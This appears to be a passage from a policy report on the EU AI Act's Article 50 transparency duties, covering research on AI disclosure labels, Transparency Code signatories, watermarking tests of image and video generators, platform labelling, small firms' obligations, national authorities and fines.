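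Only the detailed version reduced trust and made people less willing to subscribe, even though about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it. Both versions made participants more likely to check an article's source, and the longer one had the larger effect. The researchers treat source-checking as a sign of lower trust, but it may be what a transparency rule should encourage. The experiment was small, and a real newspaper's reputation may soften the effect. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, a study of real stories with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, found that disclosures both helped and hurt trust.

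### Whether labels make text less persuasive

A reader can distrust a newspaper for using AI and still accept its argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-known policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author.

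On average, the messages increased support for the policies by 9.74 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, with an estimated effect of 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

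This result is more surprising than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result with chatbots, which almost all participants recognised as AI without a label. In the experiment with written messages, only 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had. The label therefore gave many readers new information, but it did not make the argument less convincing.

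The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. Gallegos and colleagues think readers may judge such arguments on their content, regardless of who wrote them. A label might matter more for a personal story or an emotional appeal. The participants also had few firm opinions on the policies, unlike residents who have argued for months about their swimming pool.

Readers can see from the label where the summary came from, and some may then check the article, but the label does not correct a wrong closing date. An editor who checks the facts can correct it, and the exception gives the newspaper a reason to pay for that work.

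## How prepared companies and national authorities were

A newspaper can prepare for Article 50 by changing how its editors work, but the provider of an image generator needs machine-readable marks, and national authorities need staff who can check them. When the duties began on 2 August 2026, the largest AI companies already marked most of their images but were less advanced in marking text. The evidence on smaller companies is older and suggests they were less prepared. In March 2026, 19 of the 27 member states had not given the Commission a contact point that was due in August 2025.

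### Who signed the Transparency Code

Signing the Transparency Code was the easiest way for a company to announce that it was preparing. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and roughly half of them were small or recently founded. On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labels, so 56 had signed both. A company can choose which sections to sign but must accept every commitment in them, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

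The signatories include:

- AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Synthesia;
- companies that sell marking technology, such as Trufo and KeeeX;
- advertising groups, including Dentsu, which calls itself the first global one to sign;
- news outlets, most of them Lithuanian or Greek;
- large companies from other industries, such as Lufthansa, Iberdrola and Bulgari;
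- public bodies, such as the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

The total somewhat overstates how widely the Code has spread. The advertising networks McCann and Universal Media each appear seven times, once for each city where they have an office. Few well-known newspapers from the larger member states have signed. They may see little benefit in the section on labels if their editors review AI-written text anyway, because reviewed text needs no label.

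Amazon, Apple, xAI, TikTok, Adobe, Midjourney and ElevenLabs were not on the November list, which gives no reasons for their absence. Amazon signed the GPAI Code but not this one, while Meta did the opposite. Legal objections alone don't explain the absences, since Google signed the final version after complaining in its response to the second draft that many provisions still had no clear legal basis or were disproportionate.

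A company that has not signed may still mark its output. In a test in September, Adobe's and xAI's generators attached digitally signed metadata to their files. Google also says it works with Apple and ElevenLabs, among others, on watermarks that different providers can use.

### What the largest companies said they had done

OpenAI started adding C2PA metadata to its images in 2024. By the end of July 2026, it also used Google's SynthID watermark on them and was extending the work to audio, according to OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). For text, it promised only to expand its measures "as standards and tooling continue to mature".

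Text was therefore the largest gap in OpenAI's announced measures. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already built a text watermark but withheld it, and that Google had introduced one in 2024. So an imperfect form of the technology already existed. However, OpenAI had until 2 December to mark text from systems already on the market.

In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Karen Massin (2026), Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, pointed to SynthID and C2PA, both of which Google had adopted before the duty began. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Meta's Markus Reinisch (2026) cited the company's labelling of AI content on its platforms, which it announced in February 2024, and a research demonstration of a tool that detects images from Meta AI. Reinisch did not describe how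 Meta would mark text.

Google and Meta warned that too many labels could confuse people. That is a reasonable concern about visible notices, but it hardly applies to the duty that mainly affects them as providers, which is to add machine-readable marks that people do not see.

Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed the marking section. Both were already marking some images in 2025, when researchers found C2PA metadata in pictures from Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat.

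Outsiders can check only part of what the companies announce. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that Article 50 requires neither an independent audit nor a shared test for marks. On 12 August Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

### What tests of image and video generators found

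The best baseline is *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), a study of 50 widely used image generators that was later published in a journal as *Missing the Mark*. The researchers asked each generator for a picture of "A PhD student" and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and read the providers' documentation.

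They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Companies that had developed both the model and the product did much better than the rest:

| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems with marks in at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses its own model | 10 | 8 |
| The company uses another developer's model and generally says so | 15 | 6 |
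| Open model on the Hugging Face platform | 10 | 2 |
| The company uses a model it does not name, under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

Only four systems (8%) always put a visible label on the deepfake. Another five had labels that users could leave out, in some cases by paying. The 8% figure is not a compliance rate, because the labelling duty did not yet apply. Article 50(4) also places that duty on the deployer, who can add a label after downloading an unlabelled picture.

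The same research group worked with a colleague in St. Gallen on a new test, which *Drowning in AI Slop* describes. On 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the duties began, they made 17 images and videos with ten well-known tools. They asked for "hyperrealistic" footage of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark, but the quality of the marks varied:

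| Marks the researchers could detect | Files | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata and a watermark | 4 | Gemini (image and video), OpenAI (image), Runway (image) |
| Signed metadata only | 7 | CapCut, Grok and Adobe (image and video each), OpenAI (video) |
| Metadata without a verifiable signature | 4 | Meta AI (image), HappyHorse (video), Kling AI (image and video) |
| None | 2 | Luma (image and video) |

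The Transparency Code requires signatories to use both signed metadata and a watermark for images and video. Of the three signatories in this test, only Google had detectable marks of both kinds in every file. This does not prove that OpenAI or Meta broke a commitment, because their existing systems had until December to comply. The researchers also had only Google's and OpenAI's tools for detecting watermarks, so they may have missed one that Meta can read. Luma's files carried a visible logo, which does not replace a machine-readable mark. Repeating the test after 2 December would give stronger evidence, because the transition period would no longer excuse a missing mark.

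The marking rates of 38% and almost 90%, measured a year and a half apart, are not directly comparable because the first test included dozens of small apps, while the second covered only well-known tools. The five products in both tests, from OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Runway and xAI, allow a fairer comparison. All five already marked their images in 2025. By September 2026 four of them had added a second kind of mark or moved to signed metadata, so the improvement among large providers was mostly in the quality of their marks. The September test left out the small apps that did worst in 2025, so it does not show whether they improved.

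### Whether viewers learned that the content was AI-generated

Although Article 50 does not require platforms to read marks and show labels to viewers, several large ones have promised to.

In October 2025 Indicator reported that it had published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. In March 2026 it repeated the test for its article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14%.

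IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains one of the gaps. Meta AI identified its pictures with a standard metadata field that Instagram read, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently did not, so their viewers saw no label even though the provider had marked the pictures.

Labelling had improved somewhat by the September test. Four platforms labelled 36 of the researchers' 59 uploads within a day: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. TikTok now recognised the picture from Meta AI, but it missed both files from OpenAI, although these carried signed metadata. Instagram showed some of its labels only in the post's description, where few people will look.

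The platforms also removed most of the metadata. When the researchers downloaded their posts again, only the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read had mostly survived. This supports the Code's requirement for a watermark as well as metadata.

The researchers also collected 10,722 users' posts in late August and examined 500 closely. Among the posts found with search terms such as "war", "flood" and "politician", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. The median view count for all deepfakes in the sample with available figures was 160,000.

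These unlabelled posts do not necessarily breach Article 50. Some uploaders were probably private individuals, who have no duty to label, and others may have posted them before August. The researchers also had to judge by eye which posts were deepfakes, and they probably missed the most convincing ones. But the result shows how little viewers could rely on labels in the first month.

On 2 December Facebook announced that it would limit the reach of unlabelled AI-generated content, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). The policy could affect more posts than Article 50(4) does, because it gives private users a reason to label too. It will not help much with content that Facebook fails to recognise as AI-generated.

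### Small firms that build on other companies' models

A hypothetical six-person firm in Tallinn has an app that adds furniture to photographs of empty rooms. Estate agents use it to advertise flats. The firm pays a large developer for access to an image model and sells the app under its own name.

The firm is the provider of the app, so it must mark every picture. The estate agent is the deployer and must label the picture if buyers could mistake the furnished room for a real one. This division was less clear when the firm had to start preparing. In 2025 Rijsbosch and colleagues thought that a company in its position would typically be both provider and deployer. The firm would then also have had to use software to recognise which of its customers' pictures were deepfakes, or put a visible label on all of them. Recognising deepfakes is difficult for a firm of six people, and labelling every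 picture might drive estate agents to a competitor that ignores the rules. The Commission's guidelines remove most of this problem by treating the professional user as the deployer.

In some cases it remains difficult to tell who the provider is. For example, Hugging Face lets people try open models through a small interface on its website. It supplies the interface but does not control the model, and the model's owner can change the settings. Rijsbosch and colleagues considered it debatable which of them was the provider.

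The firm in Tallinn may use its supplier's marks, but it cannot assume that they reach the customer. The 2025 study found that marks present on a developer's own website were often missing when another company used the same model. The firm's own software may also remove the marks, for instance by deleting the metadata when it compresses a picture. The firm can check by saving a picture from its app, as a customer would, and running it through the free C2PA checking tool. A watermark is harder to test if the supplier doesn't offer a detector.

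According to a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis advised deployers to ask their suppliers how they mark content and whether they are relying on the transition until December. A small provider could sensibly ask the same questions, although its own deadline depends on when it launched its app, not on the model it uses.

Small firms would have less to do if model developers built the marks into their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues favoured this approach because a few models power many apps, so regulators could concentrate on a few developers. They suggested treating a company that sells ready-to-use access to its model as the provider of an AI system. The Commission has kept the legal distinction between models and systems, but model developers may sign the marking section voluntarily. Anthropic signed as a provider of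 both models and systems, and OpenAI says it aims to give developers signals, tools and guidance. Such support reduces a small firm's technical work, but the firm is still responsible if the marks fail.

### Whether companies needed more time

Companies had some reason to complain about the timetable, because the final Code and the guidelines appeared only weeks before the duties began. A company that had designed its marks around an earlier draft might have had to change them.

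The European Commission answers that the Code's late publication does not change a date set in the Act, and points to the four-month transition for existing generators. Supporters of the original date can also argue that the duties had been law since August 2024. Google, OpenAI and others were using the main techniques for marking images by then or soon afterwards, so they did not need the guidelines to start.

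This reply is convincing for large providers of image generators, and for the chatbot notice, which many companies could add in a day. It is weaker for text, because providers learned only from the final Code that they could leave passages of up to 200 tokens unmarked. It is also weaker for deployers. For example, an advertiser could learn from the Act that it had to label deepfakes, but only from the guidelines that a flattering AI-generated product picture might be one.

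The EU's legislators nevertheless gave the extra four months only to providers. Deployers of any size had to start labelling on 2 August. The main argument for this is that labels are easy to add. A company that was unsure whether its picture was a deepfake could label it anyway, whereas a provider may need months to build and test a watermark.

### Countries without a working authority

National authorities supervise most of the companies in these examples, including the firm in Tallinn and the estate agents. Each member state had to designate at least one market surveillance authority and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. Marcelin reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list contained contact points for eight of the 27 member states. On 13 August 高 still cited that number and described the member states as lagging behind.

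The March figure is based on notifications of contact points, so it may differ from the number of working authorities. Some governments may have chosen an authority without completing the notification, and others may have completed it since. A country can also notify a contact point before it has hired anyone who can test a watermark.

The duties apply even in a country without an authority. What is missing there is somebody to receive complaints, demand documents and impose fines. How much this matters depends on the company:

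- The AI Office supervises chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude throughout the EU, so a missing national authority makes little difference.
- An app from a small provider is usually available in several countries, and an authority in one of them can investigate it.
- A local newspaper or estate agent publishes mainly in its own country, so there may be nobody else to act against a missing label.

People can still use other laws in the meantime. For example, a buyer misled by an image that was digitally altered to make a room look larger can complain to a consumer authority. The Commission can also take a member state to the Court of Justice for failing to designate an authority, but that usually takes years.

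A new authority could in principle investigate earlier breaches, but it might not be able to fine a company for them. Article 99 leaves the detailed penalty rules to member states, and a company could argue that it cannot be punished under rules that did not exist when it acted. A country that adopts its rules late may therefore give its companies an unofficial grace period.

Checking for marks need not be expensive. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 generators with two or more pictures each and published their software for others to use. An authority with a few technical staff could run a similar test every year. It would find missing metadata quickly but would need the providers' detectors for most watermarks. Labels are harder to supervise because an official has to find the content, then establish who made it and how. Authorities will probably depend on complaints about labels.

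### Fines for breaches of Article 50

Article 99 caps fines for breaches of Article 50 by providers and deployers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The cap is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps.

| Company | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-person app developer | €800,000 | €24,000 | €24,000 |
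| Small mid-cap with 500 employees | €100 million | €3 million | €3 million |
| Large retailer | €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| Technology group | €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The Omnibus lowers the maximum fine for the company in the second row. Before the change, it would have been €15 million, equal to 15% of the company's turnover.

These are maximum amounts, and most fines should be much lower. An authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted deliberately. It must also consider the company's size, its cooperation and what it did to limit the harm. If a software update removed the app developer's marks and the developer restored them within a week, a warning might be enough. A company that removed the marks because customers disliked them would deserve a substantial fine.

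Each member state's law determines whether an authority or a court imposes fines, and whether, and how far, public bodies can be fined. A town council that publishes an unlabelled deepfake might therefore face a fine in one member state but not in another.

The lower limit protects small European firms from ruin, but it also applies to dishonest small companies. An app that earns €200,000 a year by selling unmarked, realistic images risks a fine of at most €6,000 for breaching Article 50. The fine could also be hard to collect. Rijsbosch and colleagues looked up the providers of 40 popular image generators and found only three based in an EU country. An order to take the app off the EU market would be a stronger threat to such a company than the fine, particularly if the app stores helped to carry it out.
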